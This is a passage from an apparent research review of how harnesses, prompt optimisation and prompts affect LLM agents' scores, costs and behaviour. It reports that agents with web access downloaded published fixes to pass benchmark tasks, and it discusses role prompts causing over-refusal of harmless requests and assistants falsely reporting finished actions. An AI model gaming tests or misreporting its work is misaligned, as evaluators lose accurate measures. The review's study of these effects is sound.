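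Agentless and AutoCodeRover ran without some of their usual checks, so their low scores may be unfair. Without them, the gaps between harnesses are still 41, 9 and 32 points for the three models. Each model tried each task only once per harness, but chance is very unlikely to produce a 41-point gap on 100 tasks. Zhao and colleagues also point out that, with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the harnesses together solved 79 tasks, 16 more than the best harness alone. That is weaker evidence, because six tries in a single harness would also have solved more tasks than one try.

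*When Agents Fail* ran every task four times, which rules out chance more firmly. It tested four models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, though one model couldn't take two of the benchmarks. MiniMax M3 solved 63% of a set of 45 programming tasks in OpenCode and 31% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, the same model scored 87% in Codex CLI and 21% in OpenCode. On ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode and 12 in both Pi and Codex CLI. The unissued requests don't explain this gap, because the Pi and Codex CLI runs without them scored almost as badly.

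### Evidence that it mostly changes the cost

Liu and Han, at Shandong University, measured how much results change when the same setup is run again, which most harness comparisons leave out. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted most of the remaining 447.

On the hard tasks, rerunning the same setup typically switched 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13%, and changing the model switched 26%. If a harness had particular strengths, it should do better than other harnesses on the same tasks each time. For two of the models, Liu and Han compared pairs of harnesses on tasks where, in both runs, one harness passed and the other failed. The same harness passed both times in five cases, and a different one passed each time in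 seven.

The larger set is enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, although one sends about twenty times as much fixed text as the other.

An earlier version of the study covered five models. Dickson (2026) reported in VentureBeat, in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were equivalent within five points on both models tested on the larger set, while costs differed by up to a factor of three. When the study covered seven models, the largest cost gap was about fourfold.

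A strong model also seems able to work around missing tools. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then tried a version from a year earlier. Each time, the number of hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved differed from its usual results by at most one.

They found some exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

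Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, had reached a similar result in July. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness. With only 50 tasks, each is worth 2 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality.

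Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on a much larger set of tasks, the 642 that remained after they repaired SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Here, the model accounts for about nine times as much of the variance in outcomes as the harness, almost the reverse of the ratio in the disclosure paper. Dan and colleagues included a clearly weaker model, Inkling, which increases the model's share. Both the model and the harness account for far less of the variance than differences between tasks and between runs. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also solve nearly every task, so no harness could have raised their scores by much. The 51 hardest tasks left more room for improvement, but the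 number solved still varied across harnesses by only one for GLM-5.3 and four for Kimi K3. Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of them, depending on the harness.

Vendors often suggest that their own harness suits their model best. Arjmandi tested this on 80 private tasks, comparing the vendors' harnesses with a neutral one called deepagents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Claude's results differed by task type, with Anthropic's harness 9 points behind deepagents on tasks from real code repositories and 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs another test.

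Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the evaluation company Arena reached much the same conclusion in a study called HarnessTax. Dickson reports that they ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, three times per task, and that changing the harness shifted success rates by only a few points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) adds that the best pairing of model and harness solved 97.8% of its attempts on one of the two test sets, so those tasks may have been too easy to show much difference.

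### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Largest gap in score for one model | Largest reported gap in cost or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 | 13 points | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 × 6 | 100 | 44 points | over 20 times the tokens |
| *When Agents Fail* | 4 × 4 | six benchmarks | 74 points | over 10 times the tokens |
| Liu and Han | 7 × 3 | 45 to 492 | 14 points | 4 times the cost |
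| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 | 8 points | about 40 times the tokens |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 7.5 points | twice the tokens |

These results are easier to reconcile if most working harnesses perform about equally well and some pairings of model and harness are partly broken. A study that included a broken pairing would report a huge gap between harnesses.

*When Agents Fail* gives the clearest example of a harness changing a model's score. On AgentSkillOS, a test in which agents produce files, MiniMax M3 scored 93 in OpenCode and 36 in Codex CLI. Only about a third of the Codex CLI runs ended normally and produced output the grader could read, but those runs averaged about 95. The model could do the work in either harness but usually failed to deliver it in Codex CLI.

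A harness can also score poorly because of how it is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Anyone comparing harnesses with the basic version would have blamed the harness for a fault in the benchmark's software.

An output limit can make a model and harness work badly together in a less obvious way. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes wrote responses so long that they hit the cap. In Claude Code this happened in 52 attempts, and the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Liu and Han then reran 73 affected tasks with a higher cap, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. That increase could be due to chance, and it amounts to only six or seven extra tasks per run, while OpenCode was behind by more than 35. The cap therefore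 probably explains only part of the gap.

Gaps between harnesses in a single run can shrink when the test is repeated. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. Many advertised improvements are smaller than 5 points, including the 2.4-point lead over Claude Code that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI claims for its own harness.

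Agents can also look up the answers. The problems in these tests come from public projects, so the original fixes are often on GitHub. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, agents downloaded the fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it seemed to have solved. Once they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of these. A harness that makes web access easier can therefore raise a score without making the agent better at programming.

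Benchmark tasks may be faulty. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones. Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 45.9% and 55.4% predate these repairs, so the gap between them might be larger or smaller on the corrected tasks.

Even so, some differences remain. *When Agents Fail* reports gaps of more than 50 points with four runs per task, which are too large to be chance, and Zhao and colleagues found gaps of 32 and 41 points among four complete harnesses. But a company can't assume that its own model would show a similar gap, or that the best harness for one model will also be the best for the next.

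### Do weaker models gain more?

One popular explanation is that an elaborate harness makes up for a weak model, so studies find large effects with weak models and small effects with strong ones. *Beyond the Model* tested this by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, ranging from weaker to stronger, in mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode.

On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the results for the Qwen models fit the explanation. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results fit less well. OpenCode made little difference for the weakest model, helped those in the middle more, and made almost no difference for the strongest, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent.

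The pattern reversed on two more open-ended tests, where agents had to write a whole program or work out how to use an existing code repository. Only the stronger models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full program-writing test, OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A weak model may be unable to use the extra tools when the task has no familiar routine.

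Other studies do little to support the explanation. In Liu and Han's tests, the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did best in the minimal harness, solving 15 and 13 of the hard tasks in two runs, compared with 11 and 10 in Claude Code. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code on the larger set. Inkling, the weakest model in Dan and colleagues' comparison, was the most sensitive to the harness, but it did worse in Pi than in the simpler mini-SWE-agent.

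Weaker models are not always more sensitive to the choice of harness. In *When Agents Fail*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's scores on ClawMark stayed within 11 points across the four harnesses, while those of the stronger Kimi K2.7 varied by 58 points.

Features that make a harness more elaborate can also have opposite effects. *Beyond the Model* added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on the program-writing test. Dedicated file tools raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points, and helper agents with task-specific jobs raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. General-purpose helper agents and compression lowered scores. Planning raised both models' scores slightly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites another study in which planning raised accuracy for weaker models and mainly saved money for stronger ones. A company with a weak model therefore has more reason to test particular features than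 to buy the most elaborate product.

### Where the cost comes from

On every call, the harness sends the fixed text and the whole history again. If the fixed text has P tokens, each step adds h tokens to the history, and the run takes n steps without compression, then

total input = nP + h × n(n − 1) / 2

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, runs on the hard tasks took an average of 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history in both, Claude Code sends 1.7 million tokens of fixed text and 5.4 million of history over a run, about 7.1 million in total. In mini-SWE-agent, the fixed text takes only 0.1 million tokens, but the history takes 9.9 million. The harness that sends the least fixed text per call can therefore use the most tokens overall, as mini-SWE-agent did in Liu and Han's measurements for this model.

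With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Claude Code's success rate was not detectably higher. The two harnesses took about the same number of steps, so the difference in cost came from how much text they sent per step. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Because the difference depends on the model, a company has to measure the cost with the model it uses.

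These gaps are smaller in cost than in tokens, because nearly all the input in these runs was repeated text, and providers charge less for text they have already processed. DeepSeek charges about 3% of its full input price for such text, and the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges about 29%.

Harnesses also count tokens differently. Arjmandi corrected an initial set of cost figures because some software includes repeated text in its input total and other software lists it separately. The initial figures had overstated the neutral harness's costs by roughly 5 to 8 times. On the corrected figures, that harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own, but because records are missing, even which harness cost more is uncertain.

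Something similar may have inflated the 40-fold gap that Vats and Golev reported. Their figures imply that Goose used fewer than 800 tokens per turn with one of the models, which is very little for an agent that rereads its instructions and history every turn. Goose reports only a single total, while the totals for the other two harnesses include repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one likely cause of the gap. OpenCode probably used more tokens, but a company shouldn't expect its bill to be 40 times as high.

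Weinberger and Hozez did find a large difference in cost, of 5 to 30 times, between Claude Code and Pi on small programming tasks, where a long block of fixed text makes up much of the cost of a short run. Park and colleagues found that benchmark runs were two to three times shorter than real ones, in both tokens and turns. In longer runs the history makes up more of the cost, so the way a harness stores and compresses it matters more than these tests suggest.

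### From programming to office work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where an agent can run tests to check its own work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on office work, using 100 tasks built with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. A typical task is to build a spreadsheet that models the purchase of a company, or a slide deck for a client, and takes a banker about five hours.

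Bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. A score is the weighted share of criteria that the work meets. An agent running Gemini 3 Flash opened the files and graded the work, and it agreed with human bankers on 88% of the criteria, about as often as the bankers agreed with each other.

The main results use OpenCode. To test the effect of the harness, Lau and colleagues ran two models in three harnesses, three times each.

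| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6, score | Claude Opus 4.6, minutes per task | GPT-5.2, score | GPT-5.2, minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 11.7 | 56.1 | 16.3 |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 11.7 | 54.5 | 29.5 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 14.8 | 56.7 | 17.1 |

Scores differed across harnesses by 0.3 points for one model and 2.2 for the other, while repeated runs varied by up to 1.5 points. Running time differed far more. GPT-5.2 took 1.8 times as long in OpenHands as in OpenCode and scored slightly lower. Claude Opus 4.6 took equally long in OpenHands and OpenCode, and was slowest in Goose.

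Better instructions helped more clearly. Scores rose significantly when the bankers added background knowledge and formatting rules to the prompts, much as human-written plans had helped in EnterpriseOps-Gym. But no harness made the work good enough to use. Bankers rated none of the outputs they reviewed as ready to send, and the best model, GPT-5.4, met a looser standard of acceptability on 16% of tasks.

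Liu and Han found a similar result with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, where the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. But on ClawMark and AgentSkillOS, which also resemble office work, the same model could score five times as much in one harness as in another. This may be because all the harnesses in *BankerToolBench* worked properly with both models, while some pairings of model and harness in the other tests did not.

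For the leave assistant, a few dozen realistic requests should be enough to expose a broken pairing, since a gap of 50 points shows up quickly. The team should check the records as well as the scores. Kimi K2.7 ended normally in at least 99% of its ClawMark runs in Pi and Codex CLI but scored only 12, so a dashboard that counts completed runs would not have revealed the problem. If two working harnesses score within a few points of each other, the team would need hundreds of requests to tell which is better, but it can choose between them on cost and how long employees wait.

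## Searching for better prompts by algorithm

Instead of spending weeks rewording the leave assistant's prompt by hand, the HR team could use prompt optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for a prompt that scores better on a set of examples. Another language model usually writes the candidate prompts. The method doesn't change the parameters of the assistant's model, so a company that rents its model can use it too.

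### The loop

The team needs questions with known answers and a grader. It divides the questions into a training set, which supplies failures to learn from, a validation set, which decides between candidate prompts, and a held-out set, which stays unused until the end. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical loop:

1. Run the current prompt on the training questions and grade the answers.
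2. Give another model the prompt and the questions it got wrong, and ask for revised versions.
3. Score the revised versions on the validation set and keep the best.
4. Repeat a few times (that study stopped after three rounds).
5. Test the final prompt on the held-out set.

Suppose the leave assistant often quotes the British policy to Irish employees. The second model reads those failures and might add "Check the employee's country before choosing a policy". The new line stays if the validation score rises.

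### MIPROv2: combining instructions and examples

MIPROv2 is part of DSPy, an open-source framework in which developers write an application as a series of model calls and let an algorithm fill in the prompts. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) describe its three steps in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*.

It first collects worked examples by running the application on training questions and keeping the runs that score well. A model then proposes several instructions after reading a summary of the data, the structure of the application, some of the examples and the results of earlier trials.

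The last step searches for a good combination of instruction and examples. With ten instructions and ten sets of examples, testing all 100 combinations on 100 questions would take 10,000 runs. MIPROv2 uses Bayesian search, which tests a few combinations, estimates from the results which choices tend to score well, and uses that estimate to pick the next trial. For example, instruction A might score 71% with the first set of examples and 78% with the second. If instruction B scores 75% with the first set, then B with the second set is a promising trial. If that trial scores only 73%, the search lowers its estimate for the pairing and tries another. Aali and colleagues allowed 13 trials and at most three examples per prompt.

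### GEPA: rewriting from failures

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) runs a prompt on a few training tasks. It then gives a second model, the reflector, the full record of those runs, including tool calls and the grader's written feedback. The reflector works out what went wrong and rewrites part of the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to a pool.

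GEPA's pool holds every version of the prompt that does best on at least one validation task, even if another version has a higher average. One prompt might get 80% of the leave questions right but fail every question about shared leave, while another gets 70% right, including the ones about shared leave. GEPA keeps both, so a later rewrite can start from either.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of pages and writes reports with citations. The agent has two system prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and delegates, and one for a researcher that searches. A report with a wrong answer scored 0. Other reports scored up to 1, depending mainly on whether the links worked and the sources supported the claims.

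The reflector read three tasks at a time and the validation set had 24, so an accepted rewrite took about 30 runs: three to find faults, three to retest and 24 to validate. A budget of 240 runs produced six rewrites.

| Version | Made from | Prompt rewritten | Validation score | Words in both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.672 | 1,069 |
| 1 | 0 | Researcher | 0.725 | 1,754 |
| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator | 0.795 | 2,535 |
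| 3 | 2 | Researcher | 0.867 | 3,068 |
| 4 | 2 | Orchestrator | 0.874 | 3,611 |
| 5 | 4 | Researcher | 0.805 | 4,039 |
| 6 | 4 | Orchestrator | 0.840 | 4,336 |

GEPA made the winning prompt, version 4, from version 2 even though version 3 already scored higher, which the pool allows. The useful new rules were simple ones, such as putting the answer first, making one claim per citation and checking that the cited page supports the claim.

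Written feedback seems to matter. When Lumer and colleagues replaced the separate comments on links, relevance and support with a single number, an average gain of 0.075 on new tasks became an average loss of 0.021, though each figure comes from only two optimisation runs. A grader for the leave assistant should therefore mark an answer wrong and also record that it used the wrong country's policy.

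### A coding agent in a single pass

In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code instead of the loop. They gave it a folder of another agent's recorded runs and asked it to write rules that would make that agent more accurate and efficient. Claude Code wrote small programs to count errors across all the runs, read the runs that looked most informative, and produced a file that became the new system prompt. In one set of runs, it found that 123 of the agent's 284 tool calls were exact duplicates. An optimiser that reads three runs at a time could easily miss these duplicates.

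The agent being improved ran on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. The table shows its success rates (%).

| Test | Original prompt | Single pass | GEPA, same data | GEPA, extra validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | not rerun |
| Retail support | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 46.7 |
| Telecom support | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 |

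With the same data, the single pass gained 16.6 points on average and GEPA gained 10.9. Nearly all of that difference comes from telecom support. On the other three tests, the single pass gained 15.4 points on average and GEPA 15.1. GEPA also had to select prompts using the same tasks it had learned from. When Singh and colleagues gave it separate validation tasks, it scored higher than the single pass on retail support as well as spreadsheets. Each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, so gaps of a few points mean little.

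The single pass cost about $1.60 per prompt, compared with an average of $2.10 for GEPA. The single pass appeals to companies mainly because it needs only recorded runs, which a product in daily use already generates. But it can't learn from situations that never came up in those runs.

### Seven benchmarks and a reordered leaderboard

Aali and colleagues tested whether elaborate searches beat simple prompts. They used Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a framework that usually tests every model with one fixed prompt. They ran six models with five prompting methods on seven benchmarks covering general reasoning, mathematics and medicine.

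| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4% |
| DSPy's layout with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| Random search over examples, and MIPROv2 (average of the two) | 66.3% |

The best method for each model beat HELM's prompt by an average of 6 points. Aali and colleagues chose the best method using the test scores themselves, but this inflates the gain only slightly, because step-by-step reasoning alone gained 5.7 points. Step-by-step reasoning was also the most efficient method, since the two optimisers added almost nothing to its gain and needed many trial runs.

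Searching for prompts by algorithm is likely to help companies less now that most models reason without being told to. The only model in the study with built-in reasoning, o3-mini, gained just 2.3 points from the method that worked best for it.

The models' rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed at about 84%. Other changes were within the margin of error. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best ones, but each score was uncertain by about 3 points. (Whether a fair comparison should use shared or tuned prompts is a matter of test design.)

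Optimisation can also lower scores. With MIPROv2, Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 64.7% to 56.5%. MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, far fewer than the 200 examples it is meant to have.

### Why the best of twenty looks too good

These optimisers mostly keep whichever prompt scores highest on the validation set. Part of a high score is usually luck, so the chosen prompt tends to look better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

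Imagine that the HR team has 20 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each one on 100 separate questions. The standard error, which is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the true one, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points

The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 78.6%. The team will think it has gained 8.6 points when it has gained nothing. The table shows how this error grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions.

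| Equally good prompts | Expected excess, 100 questions each | Expected excess, 400 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 5.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points |

Giving every prompt the same 100 questions reduces the problem, because an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't help any one prompt to win. Only the questions on which prompts disagree affect their ranking. Two unrelated prompts with 70% accuracy would disagree on about 42 of 100 questions. If every pair of the 20 prompts disagrees on only 10, the winner's expected excess falls from 8.6 to about 4.2 points. The set may still be easier or harder than the questions employees ask, so the team needs to test the winner on fresh questions.

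In practice, some prompts really are better than others. If the true differences and the noise both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance of noise)

With a standard deviation of 3 points for true accuracy and 4.6 for noise, the share is 9 / (9 + 21), or 30%. The winner will look about 10 points better than the average prompt but will actually be about 3 points better. Choosing it still makes sense, but the team shouldn't promise a 10-point gain.

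Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, optimised the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in eight rounds. In each round they tested new versions on real users and promoted the one that most raised the share who came back the next day. Multiplying the measured gains together gave a rise of 29.4%, or 13.2% after correcting for the winner's curse. Only two of the eight rounds had a clear result on their own.

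The loss can be much larger with few validation questions. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, had GPT-4.1-mini write 20 prompts for problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and kept the one that scored best on 15 validation problems. That prompt scored 80% on the validation problems and 48% on the test problems. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% on 30 validation questions and 51.5% on the test, where the original prompt had scored 48.1%. Choosing the best of 20 prompts partly by luck would explain about 17 points of the 45-point gap between validation and test on IFBench, so the test questions were probably also harder.

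### Rankings that change with the sample

Testing every prompt on the same questions doesn't make the choice of the best prompt reliable. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, GSM8K and MMLU. They ran three small open models on five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions. Within a sample, every prompt got the same questions, and the software always picked the most likely token, so only the choice of questions varied.

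In five samples of 200 MMLU questions each, Mistral 7B had a different best prompt every time. Phi-3-mini's rankings on GSM8K looked much steadier, with an average correlation of 0.91 between samples of 200, but three different prompts still came first across the samples. Du and colleagues found that bad prompts reliably ranked low, but the order of the good ones changed from sample to sample.

This instability does limited harm, because a team loses little by picking the wrong one of several nearly equal prompts. But it means a slightly higher score is no reason to replace a prompt that already works.

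Du and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which picks the prompt with the highest value of

average score − standard deviation / √(number of samples)

The rule favours prompts that do well consistently. Compared with choosing the prompt with the highest average, it improved accuracy in six of 18 settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in eight. It helped most for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with samples of 50, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%, but the overall evidence is weak.

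### Gains that stay in the training set

An optimiser can also overfit by changing the prompt in ways that help only with the training questions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, let an agent run the whole search, deciding what to test and when to go back to an earlier version. In a run on AIME problems, the agent added mathematical tips to the prompt. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.2%.

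Both differences are small. The rise is probably three more correct answers on the 45 training problems. The fall is two answers out of 225, because the validation score covers 45 problems with five tries each. The tips may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped with new problems. The agent reached the same conclusion and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt. Its final version scored 52.0% on the test problems, and the version with the best validation score got 49.3%, a difference of four answers out of 150.

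In the deep-research study, the overfitting was visible in the prompts because the reflector had copied in training questions, along with their answers and web addresses. This material made up 52% of the winning orchestrator prompt and 39% of the researcher prompt. The validation score rose by 0.202, but the score on 500 held-out tasks about other topics rose by only 0.079.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the validation score was too high mainly because GEPA had picked the winning prompt on 24 tasks with a noisy judge. The copied answers are an unlikely explanation, because the validation tasks didn't share any topics with the training tasks either. When the team tested the winning prompt on the 24 training questions, where the copied answers should have helped most, the gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The improvement itself was real, since two further optimisation runs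 gave held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

If an optimiser copies "16 weeks" from a training question into the leave assistant's prompt, the assistant may keep giving that answer after the policy changes. The team should read the winning prompt and delete any facts that belong in the documents. Lumer and colleagues did this, keeping only the general rules, and the shortened prompt retained about 57% of the gain on 100 tasks. With so few tasks, they couldn't tell whether the missing 43% was a real loss.

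### How often optimisation beats a plain prompt

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six optimisation methods on four tasks, three times each. With Claude Haiku, 49% of the 72 runs scored lower than a plain prompt without examples. The share was even higher with Amazon Nova Lite. But on one task all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. A change with no real effect would also score below the baseline about half the time, so the 49% doesn't mean that half of the runs made the prompt worse.

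Optimisation did better in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), which had a preregistered analysis plan. The test score rose in 37 of 54 runs. Of the other 17, 13 were on IFEval, a test of following instructions on which the original prompt already scored 90.8%. Accuracy rose substantially on two question-answering tests, where the original prompt had an obvious fault to correct because at least 90% of its answers were in the wrong format.

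Prompt optimisation may help strong models less because they make fewer mistakes to correct. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* ran 141 optimisations on eight models, and no method raised GPT-5.6's average score. Across the models, one method, MIPROv2, lowered the score more often than it raised it. Optimisation may also work less well with few training examples. *MAGE* (2026) found that with 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every tested optimiser that learns by reflecting on failures. Lumer and colleagues succeeded with only 24 training tasks, possibly because their grader gave detailed feedback.

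Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer an explanation for why searching for better prompts helps on some tasks and not others. They generated 16 system prompts and sampled 128 answers to each question with each prompt, to separate real differences between prompts from random variation between answers. On IFBench, the differences between prompts were larger than the random variation, and GEPA improved the score of the small model they used. GEPA didn't help on AIME, where the random variation was larger. Other studies did find gains from GEPA on AIME with GPT-4.1-mini, so the result may depend on the model.

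Using more questions reduces the noise, but it can also hide the differences between prompts when different prompts work better for different questions, as Sadrieh found for templates. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on only two AIME problems where the choice of prompt strongly affected the results, and the resulting prompt improved results on other reasoning tests. An HR team could try something similar by looking for groups of questions, such as those about shared leave, whose answers are affected by the same instruction.

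A prompt tuned on a public benchmark is a poor substitute for this work. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that revisions which help on one benchmark often fail on another.

A simple search can be enough. Chen's method shows a model a few random examples, asks it for a prompt, and keeps whichever prompt scores best on the validation questions. On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, it raised the average score from 50.2% to 61.1%, the same as GEPA, with fewer than half as many runs. However, Chen gave the simple method a larger budget on one benchmark after a weak first result, and without that its average would have been about 59.6%. GEPA was still better on mathematics and on questions that need facts from several documents. On three benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that a random search guided by a summary of errors came within about a point of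 their more complex agent. A company could therefore begin with a few dozen generated prompts and move to a longer search only if it beats the best of these on held-out questions.

Searching for a better prompt won't help much if the fault isn't in the prompt. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAPO* that systems with several steps can fail in retrieval, reasoning or formatting, and that optimising prompts alone can miss the weak step. The HR team should therefore supply the correct page by hand, repeat its test, and optimise the answering prompt only if the answers are still wrong.

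## How instructions and setting change behaviour

An assistant that knows the leave policy perfectly can still agree with an employee who wrongly insists on an extra week, or refuse to answer a harmless question. It might also reveal why a colleague is off sick, change a record that nobody asked it to change, or report that it has filed a request when it hasn't. These behaviours reflect tendencies rather than abilities, and instructions, goals, tools and the apparent setting all affect them.

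A change in behaviour has a direction, which an accuracy score can hide. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, measure it by comparing a prompt that favours one answer with a neutral prompt:

shift = share of that answer under the favouring prompt − share under the neutral prompt

Suppose an instruction to look for reasons why an employee qualifies raises the leave assistant's approvals from 50 to 60 in 100 borderline cases. If half of the ten extra approvals are correct, accuracy stays the same, but the assistant has become more lenient.

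### Roles and refusals

A single sentence in the system prompt can change how often a model refuses. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave models roles such as "You are a tax accountant", and a second version in which the accountant helps clients evade taxes. They sent the models 300 harmful requests about science and medicine, and 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

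The accountant role moderately raised the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely. The tax-evader role raised it sharply, although it describes a criminal. But it also made the models refuse many more of the harmless requests, of which they had fully refused less than 10% on average without a role. The apparent gain in safety was largely a general reluctance to answer. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore combine the two tests:

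adjusted safety = (share of harmful requests handled safely + share of harmless requests not refused) / 2

A model that refuses everything scores 50% on this measure.

A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care led to more safe responses with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Laukkonen helped devise the prompt, so someone else needs to test it. The tax-evader result is more useful for the HR team. If the system prompt asks the leave assistant to watch for fraud, the test set should include innocent questions that sound suspicious, such as whether sick leave can directly follow a holiday.

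### Does a model hold a view?

Researchers and journalists sometimes give models political or moral questionnaires and report what the models "believe". *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such answers stay the same when the prompt changes. It tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of factual questions and three of opinion questions, including items from the World Values Survey. The models had to pick one labelled option, and the software always chose the most likely token.

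For each question and each kind of change, they calculated

consistency = number of times the commonest answer appeared / number of prompt versions

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
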